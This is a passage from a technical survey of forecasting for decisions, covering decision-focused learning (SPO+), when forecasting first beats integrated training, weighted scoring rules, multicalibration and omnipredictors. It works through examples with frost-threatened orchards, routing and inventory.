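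Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that if the calibration part of squared error goes to zero, so does the corresponding part of every other bounded proper loss. Calibeating on squared error, however, doesn't guarantee calibeating on those other losses. For example, D calibeats C on squared error, but the user with a threshold of 0.5 should still prefer C. Foster and Hart's own counterexample also uses two perfectly calibrated forecasters. The running-average method works for every proper loss that changes smoothly enough with the forecast, but not for every bounded proper loss. The loss from a yes/no decision isn't smooth enough because it jumps at the threshold.

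Complete calibeating sorts cases by the rival's forecast and the new forecast together, and requires the new forecasts to do as well as the observed frequencies in each combination. Every user with bounded losses is then guaranteed no regret from trusting the new forecasts, and loses nothing by ignoring the rival's. The method also works for several rivals at once, but it doesn't cover information that none of the forecasters used. A grower whose orchard lies in a frost hollow may still do better than the regional forecast. Protecting such growers requires calibration within groups of cases, which is called multicalibration.

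## The case for training on the loss of the decision itself

In the orchard example, forecaster B had a lower squared error than forecaster A but cost the grower more, because B's errors on the riskier nights put its forecasts on the wrong side of the grower's threshold of 0.2. Training on the grower's costs could have corrected those forecasts in exchange for larger errors elsewhere. This is the main argument for training on the loss of the decision itself. No realistic model matches the true probability in every case, so the training loss determines where the errors fall. They should fall where they cost the user least, which depends on what the user will do with the forecast.

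### When one prediction can't replace another

*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples in which training on one loss discards information needed to minimize another. In the first, an outcome y is 0 with probability 0.4 and is otherwise uniformly distributed between 0.8 and 1. For instance, y could be the share of an online course that a student completes, if 40% of students never start. The mean, 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, minimizes expected squared error (the paper's first version misprints it as 0.45). The median, about 0.833, minimizes expected absolute error.

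| Prediction | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.196 | 0.432 |
| 0.833 | 0.282 | 0.377 |

Neither the mean nor the median can be worked out from the other. If every student completed exactly 54% of the course, the mean would still be 0.54, but the median would be 0.54 too. A forecast of the whole distribution would give both, though it is harder to learn than a single number.

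A 0/1 outcome doesn't have this problem, because a single probability describes its whole distribution. But a model that is too simple can still go wrong, as the second example shows. Suppose doctors take two measurements of each patient, x₁ and x₂, both between 0.1 and 1, and the true probability of disease is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). A doctor with threshold c should treat when this probability is above c, that is, when x₂ < x₁(1 − c)/c. If a missed case is as bad as a needless treatment, c is 0.5 and the boundary is the line x₂ = x₁. If a missed case is four times as bad, c is 0.2 and the boundary is the steeper line x₂ = 4x₁, so the direction of the best linear classifier depends on how bad each error is relative to the other.

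Recalibrating the first classifier can't produce the second. The classifier for equal costs ranks patients by x₁ − x₂. A patient with measurements 0.1 and 0.6 and another with 0.5 and 1.0 both score −0.5, but their probabilities of disease are 0.14 and 0.33. A doctor with a threshold of 0.2 should treat only the second patient. Recalibration would replace −0.5 with some other number, but both patients would get the same one. (The paper's own solution is a richer predictor that can serve many losses, which the next section covers.)

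### Weighting mistakes by their cost

The simplest way to bring the decision into training is to weight each kind of mistake by what it costs. An unprotected frost costs the grower 80 more than protection would have, and needless protection costs 20, so the weights are 4 and 1. Suppose the model's output is t and its training loss is absolute error with these weights. If the probability of frost is q, the expected loss is

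4q(1 − t) + (1 − q)t.

The best output is always 0 or 1, as with unweighted absolute error, but it now switches between them at q = 0.2. The model learns the grower's decisions without estimating a probability.

Log loss with the same weights gives a graded output, but not the true probability q. The output that minimizes it is 4q/(1 + 3q), which is 0.5 when q is 0.2. If the model were perfect, anyone could convert this output back to q, so the weights would bring no benefit. They help when the model is imperfect, because they change which cases it gets right.

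### Training on the cost of the chosen action

When a delivery firm chooses a route through a city, an error in a predicted travel time matters only if it changes the route, which depends on the predictions for other roads. Fixed weights on the errors can't account for this. Decision-focused learning instead scores a prediction by the decision it leads to. In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2017), Elmachtoub and Grigas propose a loss for any problem in which the total to be minimized is a sum of uncertain quantities, such as the travel time on each road.

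The model first predicts a list of costs ĉ, one for each road. An optimization program then finds w(ĉ), the route with the lowest predicted total. Once the true costs c are known, the loss is the true cost of that route minus the true cost of the best route:

SPO(ĉ, c) = c·w(ĉ) − c·w(c).

Here c·w is the sum of the costs of the roads on route w. If several routes tie under the prediction, the loss uses the worst of them. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by predicting zero for every road, which would make all routes tie.

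This loss is hard to train on. It stays constant while the prediction changes, then jumps when the best predicted route changes. Most training algorithms improve a model by following the slope of its loss, and here the slope is almost always zero. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derive a substitute, SPO+, in these steps:

1. Routes that are best under the prediction all have the same predicted cost, ĉ·w(ĉ). Subtracting α times each route's predicted cost and adding back α times this lowest cost therefore leaves the loss unchanged, for any number α.
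2. Taking the maximum over all routes, and not just those that are best under the prediction, can only raise the loss.
3. Set α to 2, and replace the lowest predicted cost with ĉ·w(c), the predicted cost of the truly best route, which is at least as high.

The result is

SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over w of (c − 2ĉ)·w + 2ĉ·w(c) − c·w(c).

SPO+ is never below the SPO loss. It is also convex in the prediction, so when a linear model is trained on it, any local minimum is also a global minimum.

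Suppose there are only two roads, and road 1 takes 30 minutes while road 2 takes 35. If the model predicts that road 2 will take d minutes longer than road 1, SPO+ simplifies to the larger of 5 − 2d and zero.

| Predicted minutes, roads 1 and 2 | Total squared error | Road chosen | SPO loss | SPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34, 33 | 20 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 31, 32 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 30, 35 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
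| 10, 60 | 1,025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last prediction is wildly wrong but leads to the right road. The second also leads to the right road, but SPO+ still penalizes it for coming close to the wrong choice, which gives the training algorithm a slope to follow.

Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate this with 20 invented observations of two roads whose costs are curved functions of one feature. They fit a straight line to each road's costs. The least-squares lines follow the data closely but cross far from the point where the better road changes, so drivers who rely on them take the wrong road when the feature falls between those two points. The lines with the lowest SPO loss look nothing like the data, yet drivers who rely on them take the right road every time. Any pair of lines gives this result if it crosses where the feature is between 0.8 and 0.9 and assigns the better road the lower cost on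 each side of the crossing.

SPO+ can itself lead to bad decisions. Suppose road 1 is one minute faster than road 2 on 70% of days and ten minutes slower on the rest, and the model's inputs don't distinguish between these days. Always taking road 1 wastes an average of 3 minutes a day, while always taking road 2 wastes 0.7. But average SPO+ is lowest when the model predicts that road 1 is half a minute faster, so the driver takes road 1. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that this can't happen if the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their mean, any costs are possible, and only one decision is best for the mean cost. The prediction with the lowest expected SPO+ is then the mean cost, which is also what squared error gives. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) extends this result by bounding how far a model's SPO loss can be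 from the lowest possible when its SPO+ is close to its minimum.

So in theory SPO+ has no advantage over squared error when the model is flexible enough and has unlimited data. Elmachtoub and Grigas tested cases where these conditions don't hold, using simulated routes across a 5 × 5 grid with 40 road segments. Each segment's cost depended on five features through a polynomial of degree 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8, with or without random noise of up to 50%. They trained separate linear models on SPO+, squared error and absolute error, using 100, 1,000 or 5,000 examples, and repeated each test 50 times. They also trained random forests, which average many decision trees and can fit curves.

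At degrees 1 and 2 the linear models did about equally well, with squared error slightly ahead when there was noise. At higher degrees, where a straight line fits badly, SPO+ generally did best. With 5,000 examples, the random forests did about as well as SPO+, even though their training didn't use the routing problem. With enough data, a more flexible forecasting model can therefore be an alternative to a decision-specific loss.

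### When it is better to forecast first

If the model has the right form, training on the decision's loss can be worse than forecasting first, because it uses less of the information in the data. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) give a simple example in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*. A trader takes a position z between −1 and 1 and loses zY. Y is a known feature x plus random noise, and x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The model predicts Y as x − θ, and the true θ is 0. The trader should sell when the prediction is positive and buy when it is negative, so an error in θ leads to the wrong trade only when x is between 0 and θ. The resulting average regret is θ²/2.

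Least squares estimates θ from the average gap between x and Y, which gives an expected regret of 1/(2n) after n observations if the noise has variance 1. Training directly on trading losses uses only which side of the cutoff each observation falls on, so it can't distinguish between values of θ that lie between two neighbouring values of x. Hu and colleagues ran 500 simulations at each of several sample sizes from 32 to 2,048. Over that range, regret fell about 70-fold with least squares (roughly in proportion to n^−1.02) and 16-fold with direct training (n^−0.67). Hu and colleagues also prove that forecasting first has a similar advantage in a wide class of linear problems if the model is correct and near-ties between decisions are rare enough.

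In *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) compare three methods on smooth nonlinear problems. The first fits a model by maximum likelihood, then chooses the best decision under that model. The second, integrated training, picks the model parameters whose decisions would have had the lowest loss on past data. The third uses no model and picks the decision that would have had the lowest loss on past data.

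If the model family contains the truth, they prove that forecasting first is best with enough data. Of the three methods, it is the least likely to exceed any given level of regret, and using no model is the most likely. This is because regret near the best decision is roughly proportional to the squared error in the parameters, and maximum likelihood estimates those parameters as precisely as possible in large samples. If the model family doesn't contain the truth, the order reverses. Using no model leads to the best decision as the data grows, while the other two methods can have regret that no amount of data removes. Integrated training has no more of this regret than forecasting first.

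The reversal can occur when a shop orders stock before it knows demand. In the paper's experiments, each unit of unmet demand costs 5 and each unsold unit costs 1, so the best order covers demand with probability 5/6. If demand is normally distributed with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the best order is 3.97, with an average cost of about 1.5. Now suppose the model wrongly assumes a standard deviation of 5. Maximum likelihood still finds the correct mean, so the shop orders 7.84, at an average cost of about 4.8. Integrated training sets the mean to −0.87. Negative demand is absurd, but the error in the mean cancels the error in the standard deviation, and the shop orders 3.97.

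Elmachtoub and colleagues ran tests with five products, 10 to 50 observations and 50 repetitions. Forecasting first was the best method when the model was correct and the worst when the model assumed the wrong standard deviations. The ranking reversed gradually as they made the model more wrong, and forecasting first was still best when the model was only slightly wrong. Every model is wrong, so knowing that isn't enough to choose a method. They also caution that a correct model may need so many parameters that a simpler, wrong one does better on limited data.

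Newer work is also mixed. Liu (2026), in the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning*, stresses that more accurate predictions don't generally give better decisions. Liu argues that even data collection may need to change, because the most uncertain predictions aren't always the ones that affect the decision. For example, a firm gains nothing from more data on a road that no sensible route would use. But decision-focused training is often unstable, because its loss has flat regions and sudden changes. Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, propose guiding the training with the gradient of an ordinary prediction loss, whose influence fades as training goes on.

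*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) tested how models perform when the constraints on the decision change. On shortest-path and portfolio problems, the model trained on squared error had the lowest regret, ahead of the decision-focused methods. This suggests that a model trained for one decision can perform poorly on a slightly different one.

### Weighting the thresholds that matter

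A middle course is to keep a proper loss but give more weight to the thresholds that users are likely to have, as the weighted Brier score does for medical risk models. Returning to forecasters A and B, suppose the region's growers have thresholds spread evenly over some range, and an unprotected frost costs each of them 100. Their average regret would be:

| Growers' thresholds | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
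|---|---|---|
| 0.18 to 0.22 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 0.15 to 0.25 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

A loss that weights only the narrow range favours A, which is the right choice for the grower with a threshold of 0.2. A loss that weights the wider range still favours B, so in this case weighting helps only if someone knows the thresholds quite precisely.

Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to comparing models in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*. They call a metric decision-aligned if it ranks predictions in exactly the order of their average usefulness over some weighted family of decisions. Squared error and log loss are decision-aligned for yes/no decisions, but the paper calls the weights they imply "pathological". That seems harsh on squared error, since weighting all thresholds equally is reasonable when nobody knows which ones apply. Common measures of calibration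 error are not decision-aligned, because the effect of one forecast on them depends on the other forecasts, whereas the loss from one yes/no decision doesn't depend on the others.

Their alternative is to choose a family of decisions, give them plausible weights, and use the average loss as the metric. Such metrics are always proper. In tests on ten classification and ten regression models, they matched the models' usefulness better than standard metrics did, but usefulness was measured on the kinds of decision the metrics were built from. A harder test used a wind farm that sells electricity a day ahead and pays a penalty if it produces more or less than it sold. Each metric's ranking of the models was compared with their ranking by actual payoff using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The two new metrics scored 0.16, and the standard ones scored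 between −0.24 and 0.09. But the ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile all included zero, so this is weak evidence that the new metrics would pick a better model.

Others add a penalty when a forecast gives the wrong class the highest probability. With three classes, a forecast of 0.51, 0.49 and 0 has a total squared error of 0.52 if the second class is correct. Some forecasts that rank the correct class first have a larger error, such as 0.653 in one example. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) calculates the smallest penalty that makes every right classification score better than every wrong one. With a fixed rule for breaking ties, the penalized loss stays strictly proper. For two classes, the penalty amounts to extra weight on the 0.5 threshold. In Ahmadian's experiments with ten classes, larger penalties tended to select models that classified better, but the gain was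 not distinguishable from noise, and it didn't appear in a test with 47 classes.

### What decision-specific training gives up

Training on the decision's loss means training again for each new decision. Gopalan and colleagues point out that a prediction of heart disease might inform both a daily dose of aspirin and a cardiac catheterization, which carry very different risks. Future treatments will have risks and benefits that nobody can put into a loss today, so a hospital would need to keep its training data and build a new model for each new treatment.

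The predictions may also be useless for anything other than the decision. Multiplying every predicted travel time by ten leaves the SPO loss unchanged, so a model trained on it might produce good routes but useless estimates of when a parcel will arrive. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest mixing some squared error into the loss to keep the predictions sensible. Hu and colleagues note that ordinary predictions are easier to interpret and that the person in charge can judge them before acting.

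The loss used in training may also be wrong. Suppose that, in the orchard example, a model trained on the first grower's costs outputs only "protect" or "don't protect", and outputs "protect" on the riskier nights, when the chance of frost is 0.3. If the price of protection then rises from 20 to 40, the grower should stop protecting the trees, at an average cost of 20 a night, compared with 25 for following the old model. If the model had output probabilities, the grower could have raised the threshold for protecting instead.

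Knowing the right loss isn't enough if the decision changes the outcome. The SPO loss compares routes using recorded travel times, as if those times would have been the same whichever route the driver took. That assumption is reasonable for one van, but a navigation service that sends thousands of drivers down the fastest road will slow traffic on it.

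## Training a predictor before the loss is chosen

A model trained on the loss for one decision has to be retrained for every new decision, while forecasting first can lead to bad decisions when the forecasts are imperfect. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that works for a whole family of losses, and it is meant to avoid both problems. Gopalan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021.

### What an omnipredictor guarantees

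The definition requires a family of losses and a benchmark class of decision rules. Each rule h turns the features x of a case directly into an action h(x). The class might contain every short decision tree, for example, or every weighted sum of the features. Let p(x) be the forecast for a case, and let a(p) be the best response to a forecast p under the loss ℓ. The predictor is an omnipredictor with error ε if, for every loss in the family and every rule in the class,

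E[ℓ(a(p(x)), y)] ≤ E[ℓ(h(x), y)] + ε,

where E is the average over cases. The left side is the average loss of someone who trusts the forecasts. The right side can be the average loss of the best rule in the class for that particular loss, so the omnipredictor has to compete with rules whose designers knew the loss in advance. U-calibration makes a similar comparison, but only with rules that take the same action in every case.

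The true probability function q(x) is an omnipredictor with zero error for any set of losses and any benchmark class, because the best response to q(x) minimizes the expected value of each loss.

But usually nobody can learn q. Thirty yes/no features allow more than a billion combinations, most of which will never appear in the data. A combination that appears once provides only one yes-or-no outcome for estimating q. Even with enough data, finding the pattern can take more computation than is feasible.

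### Why logistic regression isn't enough

A common shortcut is to fit a simple model of q and best-respond to its forecasts. Logistic regression, for example, assumes that the log-odds log(q/(1 − q)) are a weighted sum of the features. The forecasts approach q as the data grows if this assumption is true, but otherwise best-responding to them can be worse than ignoring the features.

An artificial distribution from Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, shows how this can happen. There are two yes/no features, and their four combinations are equally common. If the event is frost, a logistic regression fitted to unlimited data gives these forecasts:

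| Features x₁, x₂ | True probability of frost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.36 |

The grower from earlier can pay 20 to prevent a loss of 100, and so protects the trees when the forecast is above 0.2. With these forecasts, the grower pays for protection in three of the four cases and leaves the trees exposed in the second, where frost comes half the time. The average cost is 27.5, compared with 20 for protecting the trees every night.

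The forecasts do match the true frequency of frost on average in each of four groups, those where x₁ is 0, x₁ is 1, x₂ is 0 and x₂ is 1. When x₁ is 0, for example, both the average forecast and the frequency are 0.25. A predictor that is right on average in each of a collection of groups is called multiaccurate. More generally, multiaccuracy means that the forecast errors y − p have almost no correlation with any of a set of test functions. Logistic regression achieves this for its own features, because otherwise changing a feature's weight would lower the log loss. Gopalan and colleagues prove that logistic regression with a penalty on large weights keeps each correlation below the size of the penalty.

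The forecasts are not calibrated. Half of all nights get a forecast of 0.36, and none of those nights has frost. The usual remedy is to recalibrate with an increasing function, which keeps the forecasts in the same order. That can't fully fix these forecasts because the result would still be a single-index model, which applies an increasing function to one weighted sum of the features. To rank both (0, 1) and (1, 0) above (0, 0), the model needs positive weights on both features. It then ranks (1, 1) highest, although frost never happens there. In this example only the true probabilities are both calibrated and multiaccurate, so no single-index model can have both properties, even approximately.

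### Multicalibration

The first omnipredictors came from research on fairness. In 2018 Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum proposed multicalibration to protect groups that a predictor might serve badly even though it is calibrated overall. A predictor is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group in a large collection. The groups can overlap, so a 60-year-old woman counts among both women and people over 50.

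Gopalan and colleagues (2021) extend the definition from groups to arbitrary functions h of the features x, including decision rules. Among cases with the same forecast, h(x) must have almost no correlation with the outcome. If h is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, this is essentially the original definition.

They then prove that a predictor that is multicalibrated for a benchmark class is an omnipredictor for all convex losses that don't change too steeply with the action. A loss is convex if taking the average of two actions never costs more than the average of their losses. Consider all the cases given forecast p, and any rule h that might do better than the best response to p:

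1. Replace the rule's actions with two averages, one over the cases where the event happened and one over the cases where it didn't. No real rule could do this, because it would have to know the outcome. But the loss is convex, so the change can only help the rule.
2. Multicalibration makes the two averages equal. If h(x) were higher on average when the event happened, it would be correlated with the outcome. So the rule, even with this help, now takes the same action in every case.
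3. The event happens in a fraction p of these cases, so the best constant action is the best response to p. That is the action the user of the forecast already takes.

If the correlations are not exactly zero, the error is at most 2αB, where α is the largest average covariance between a rule and the outcome among cases with the same forecast, and B is the most that the loss can change per unit of action. The guarantee also covers weighted sums of the rules, with an error that grows with the total weight.

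### The three-step argument

Gopalan and colleagues (2023) found a more direct proof that also applies to nonconvex losses. It uses outcome indistinguishability, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2021. For each case, a simulated outcome ỹ is drawn at random using the forecast as its probability, so a case with a forecast of 0.3 has ỹ = 1 with probability 0.3. The predictor passes if no test in a chosen set can distinguish the simulated outcomes from the real ones.

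For omniprediction, the tests only need to compare average losses. The argument is:

1. The predictor is right about the loss of its own actions. The average loss from best-responding to the forecasts is about the same in the real and simulated worlds.
2. Its actions are the best ones in its own model. In the simulated world the forecasts are the true probabilities, so no rule can beat the best response.
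3. It is right about the loss of its rivals' actions. Each benchmark rule has about the same average loss in both worlds.

Written as a chain, this is

E[ℓ(a(p), y)] ≈ E[ℓ(a(p), ỹ)] ≤ E[ℓ(h, ỹ)] ≈ E[ℓ(h, y)].

If each approximation is accurate to within ε, the predictor is an omnipredictor with error 2ε. The middle step holds for any predictor, so training only has to make the other two hold.

To see what those two steps require, let Δ(a) = ℓ(a, 1) − ℓ(a, 0), which is how much worse action a turns out if the event happens. For any way of choosing actions from the features, the gap between the real and simulated losses is

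E[ℓ(a, y)] − E[ℓ(a, ỹ)] = E[Δ(a)(y − p)].

Protecting the trees costs the grower 20 either way, so Δ is 0 for that action, and it is 100 for leaving them exposed. Step 1 therefore requires the forecast errors to average to zero over the nights when the forecast is below 0.2 and the grower leaves the trees exposed. For a rule such as "protect only the trees in the valley", step 3 requires the errors to average to zero over the orchards outside the valley.

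In step 1 the action depends only on the forecast, so calibration is sufficient. This is the "no surprises" property of calibrated forecasts. In step 3 the action depends on the features, so the predictor must be multiaccurate for the test functions Δ(h(x)). How many tests this takes depends on the losses and the rules:

| Losses | Benchmark rules | Tests needed for multiaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, logistic loss and other losses used to fit generalised linear models | Any bounded rules | The rules themselves |
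| Any bounded loss | Rules with two possible actions | The rules themselves |
| Losses that change gradually with the action | Any bounded rules | Whether each rule's action falls in each of many narrow intervals |
| Any bounded loss | Any rules | Every bounded function of each rule's action |

In the first two rows, calibration and ordinary multiaccuracy are enough, so the predictor doesn't need to be calibrated within every group. In the last row, searching the tests can be much harder than searching the rules.

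The indistinguishability argument doesn't replace the earlier proof. Gopalan and colleagues give an example of a multicalibrated predictor that is an omnipredictor for a loss based on the fourth power of the error, but gives a wrong estimate of the loss of a benchmark rule. The predictor therefore leads to good enough decisions even though it fails step 3.

### Auditing and correcting the predictor

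The algorithm that produces such a predictor looks for a test that the current forecasts fail, corrects the forecasts and repeats. It can start from any predictor, even one that always says 0.5. Each test g(x) takes values between −1 and 1, and the set of tests includes the negative of each one. Leaving aside sampling error, the steps are:

1. Look for a test g whose average product with the forecast errors, E[g(x)(y − p(x))], is greater than ε.
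2. If there is one, change each forecast from p(x) to p(x) + εg(x), cutting off any values below 0 or above 1, and return to step 1.
3. If there isn't, measure the average calibration error. If it is greater than ε, replace each forecast value with the frequency of the event among the cases given that value, and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

The search in step 1 is an ordinary learning problem, in which an algorithm tries to predict the errors from the features. The algorithm only needs to find a test that has some correlation with the errors whenever a more strongly correlated one exists, though a weaker search means smaller corrections and more rounds.

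The algorithm must stop because every correction lowers the squared error. Suppose a test fails. Before any cutting off, the average squared distance between the new forecasts and the true probabilities is

E[(q − p − εg)²] = E[(q − p)²] − 2ε E[g(q − p)] + ε² E[g²].

The average E[g(q − p)] equals E[g(y − p)], which is greater than ε, so the middle term lowers the total by more than 2ε². The last term adds at most ε², because the absolute value of g is at most 1. The squared distance therefore falls by more than ε². Moving a forecast that is below 0 or above 1 to the nearest endpoint brings it closer to q, which always lies between 0 and 1.

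Recalibration also lowers the squared error. Replacing a forecast value with the observed frequency lowers it by the square of the gap between the two. Averaged over all cases, this reduction is at least the square of the average calibration error, so it exceeds ε² whenever step 3 requires recalibration. The squared error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so the algorithm makes at most 1/ε² corrections, counting both kinds, or 400 when ε = 0.05.

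Running the algorithm doesn't require knowing q, since the tests use only forecasts and outcomes. Squared error measures progress, but minimising it is not the goal. The algorithm stops when the forecasts pass the tests, even if they are still far from the true probabilities.

Full multicalibration takes more searching than calibration with multiaccuracy. If each search finds a test with a correlation of at least σ, the best bounds that Gopalan and colleagues cite are on the order of 1/σ² searches for calibration with multiaccuracy and 1/(ε²σ⁴) for multicalibration. With ε and σ both at 0.1, and ignoring constants, these bounds are 100 and 1,000,000 searches.

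### An example with two groups and two losses

Suppose half of a region's orchards are in a valley, where frost comes on 60% of nights, and half are on a hill, where it comes on 10%. A forecaster gives every orchard a 35% chance of frost every night. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because 35% of orchard-nights have frost.

The benchmark rules choose an action using only the orchard's location, so the algorithm tests whether the forecast errors average out in the valley and on the hill. The valley test fails at the start because the forecasts there are 0.25 too low and half the orchards are in the valley, which makes the average product 0.125, above ε = 0.05. The algorithm raises the valley forecast in steps of 0.05 until the average product is 0.05, then lowers the hill forecast in the same way.

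| Stage | Valley forecast | Hill forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.228 |
| After three valley corrections | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.201 |
| After three hill corrections | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.175 |
| After recalibration | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.165 |

After six corrections the forecasts pass both tests, but each is still wrong by 0.1. Frost occurs on 60% of nights with a forecast of 0.50 and on 10% of nights with a forecast of 0.20, so recalibration removes the remaining errors.

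Now suppose two growers with orchards in both places start using the forecasts. The first is the grower with a threshold of 0.2. The second is the neighbour with hardier trees, who would lose only 40 to frost and has a threshold of 0.5.

| Forecasts | First grower's average cost | Second grower's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 everywhere | 20 | 14 |
| 0.60 in the valley, 0.10 on the hill | 15 | 12 |

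With the original forecasts, the first grower protected every orchard and the second protected none. With the new forecasts, both protect only their valley orchards, which is the best either could do knowing only each orchard's location. The training used neither grower's costs. A third grower with a threshold of 0.05 could use the same forecasts and would protect every orchard.

### Limits of the guarantee

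An omnipredictor is only guaranteed to do as well as the benchmark class. Suppose half the nights are clear, and frost comes to the valley on 90% of clear nights and 30% of cloudy ones, and to the hill on 20% of clear nights and no cloudy ones. The forecasts of 0.60 and 0.10 are still an omnipredictor for rules based on location, but the second grower could cut the average cost from 12 to 10 by protecting only the valley orchards, and only on clear nights. To compete with that rule, the algorithm would need tests that combine location with the state of the sky.

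The guarantee also weakens for small groups. Gopalan and colleagues (2021) show that, with a rich enough set of tests, a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor within each group as well as overall, so each group can have its own loss. But the bound on the error is inversely proportional to the group's share of the cases. For a group with 1% of them, the bound is at least 100 times as large as for the whole population.

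Multicalibration can fail completely for losses that aren't convex. In one counterexample, three fair coins are tossed and the event happens if the number of heads is even. No weighted sum of the coins is correlated with the event, so a predictor that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly multicalibrated for weighted sums. Anyone who uses it to guess the outcome will be wrong half the time, but the rule "guess yes if there are at least two heads" is wrong only a quarter of the time. This rule applies a threshold to a weighted sum, so it isn't in the benchmark class, which contains only weighted sums. Multicalibration still fails with that benchmark if the loss itself applies the threshold, which makes the loss non-convex.

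The three-step argument deals with this by adding the thresholded rules to the tests. The forecast errors are correlated with whether there are at least two heads, so an audit that included this test would find the problem. But with many features, searching over thresholds of weighted sums can be computationally much harder than searching over the sums themselves.

Good decisions relative to a benchmark don't require forecasts that are right on average. Suppose frost is certain on half of all nights and impossible on the other half, and a forecaster gives a probability of 1 on the first kind and 0.2 on the second. Growers with thresholds above 0.2 always make the right choice. Those with thresholds below 0.2 protect their trees every night, which is their best constant action. The forecaster is therefore an omnipredictor with no error when the benchmark contains only constant actions. But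 the forecasts average 0.6 and frost comes half the time, so a supplier who summed them to estimate the number of frosts would overestimate it by 20%. Calibration and multiaccuracy are sufficient for omniprediction but not necessary, so someone who wants them for other reasons has to require them separately.

All these comparisons assume that the user's action does not affect the outcomes. Kim and Perdomo adapt the three-step argument to decisions that change outcomes.

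### Outcomes that aren't yes or no

For a quantity such as rainfall or demand, forecasting the mean isn't enough, as the course-completion example showed.

Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues (2024), in *Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions*, give the example of a retailer who orders t units at a wholesale price of c per unit and sells each for 1. If demand is y, the loss is ct − min(t, y). The best order is the one that demand exceeds with probability c, so the retailer should accept a 20% chance of running out when the wholesale price is 0.2 and a 60% chance when it is 0.6. If the price changes from day to day, the retailer needs to know much more about demand than its average.

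One solution is to divide the range of outcomes into intervals of width ε and forecast the probability of each. This requires about 1/ε numbers per case, and the time needed to train a calibrated predictor grows exponentially with how many numbers it forecasts. Gopalan and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of numbers sufficient to choose a nearly optimal action for every loss in a family. If the losses are even powers of the error, up to some highest power, the averages of the outcome y, y², y³ and so on up to that power are enough.

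For all convex losses that change gradually, they show that about 1/ε^(2/3) numbers are enough, and that no method of this kind can use substantially fewer. Ignoring constants, an error of 1/8 requires four numbers instead of the eight needed with intervals, and an error of 1/1,000 requires 100 instead of 1,000. Training time exponential in 100 is still impractical, so the result mainly helps with coarse forecasts and narrower families of losses.

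### How much data it takes

The early algorithms needed far more data than training on one loss. According to *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025), the data the 2023 audit-and-correct method needs to reach error ε grows as 1/ε¹⁰, compared with 1/ε² for minimising a single loss. Halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data with that method, compared with four times as much for a single loss.

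Okoroafor and colleagues almost eliminate this difference. Part of their solution is to replace calibration, which is slow to achieve, with a weaker condition. Because the loss from best-responding is essentially a mixture of losses from yes/no decisions, step 1 of the argument only needs the errors to balance around each threshold θ:

|E[s(x)(y − p(x))]| ≤ ε, where s(x) is 1 if p(x) is below θ and −1 if it is above.

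Suppose a predictor uses 100 equally common forecast values between 0.1 and 0.9, alternately 0.05 too high and 0.05 too low. Its average calibration error is 0.05. But neighbouring errors cancel, so the errors on either side of any threshold add up to at most 0.0005 per case. Okoroafor and colleagues prove that keeping these sums small, together with multiaccuracy for the tests Δ(h(x)), gives an omnipredictor with error 3ε.

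The algorithm makes forecasts one at a time, and an adversary can choose the cases and outcomes. It keeps a weight on every test and increases the weight of those that past forecasts have failed. For each new case, it adds up the weighted tests at each possible forecast and finds two neighbouring forecasts between which the total changes sign. It then picks randomly between them, so that the expected errors nearly cancel whatever the outcome. With a finite benchmark class of N rules, the total regret after T rounds is roughly √(T log N) for every loss in a broad family that includes all bounded convex losses and all bounded proper losses. This matches the best possible rate for a single known loss, apart from a factor of about √(log T), so leaving the loss open requires little extra data.

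They also convert the algorithm into one that learns from a fixed set of data, again at a near-optimal rate. The result is a random mixture of many predictors, so two patients with identical records could get different forecasts. The version that works for every family of losses takes too much computation. A faster version uses an ordinary training algorithm to find the tests, but it can need more data when the losses are simple.

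Anyone who already has a predictor can settle for a smaller benchmark, the class of corrections to its forecasts. Gopalan and colleagues (2025) showed that isotonic regression is an omnipredictor relative to monotone corrections. They proved similar guarantees for a common method that sorts the forecasts into bins with equal numbers of forecasts and replaces each forecast with the observed frequency of the outcome in its bin.

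In the logistic regression example, isotonic regression would merge the forecasts of 0.14 and 0.36 into a single forecast of 1/6, and raise 0.64 to 1. This would reduce the average cost for the grower with a threshold of 0.2 from 27.5 to 17.5, the lowest that any monotone correction can achieve. If the grower knew the true probabilities, the average cost would be 10.

### Is ordinary training already enough?

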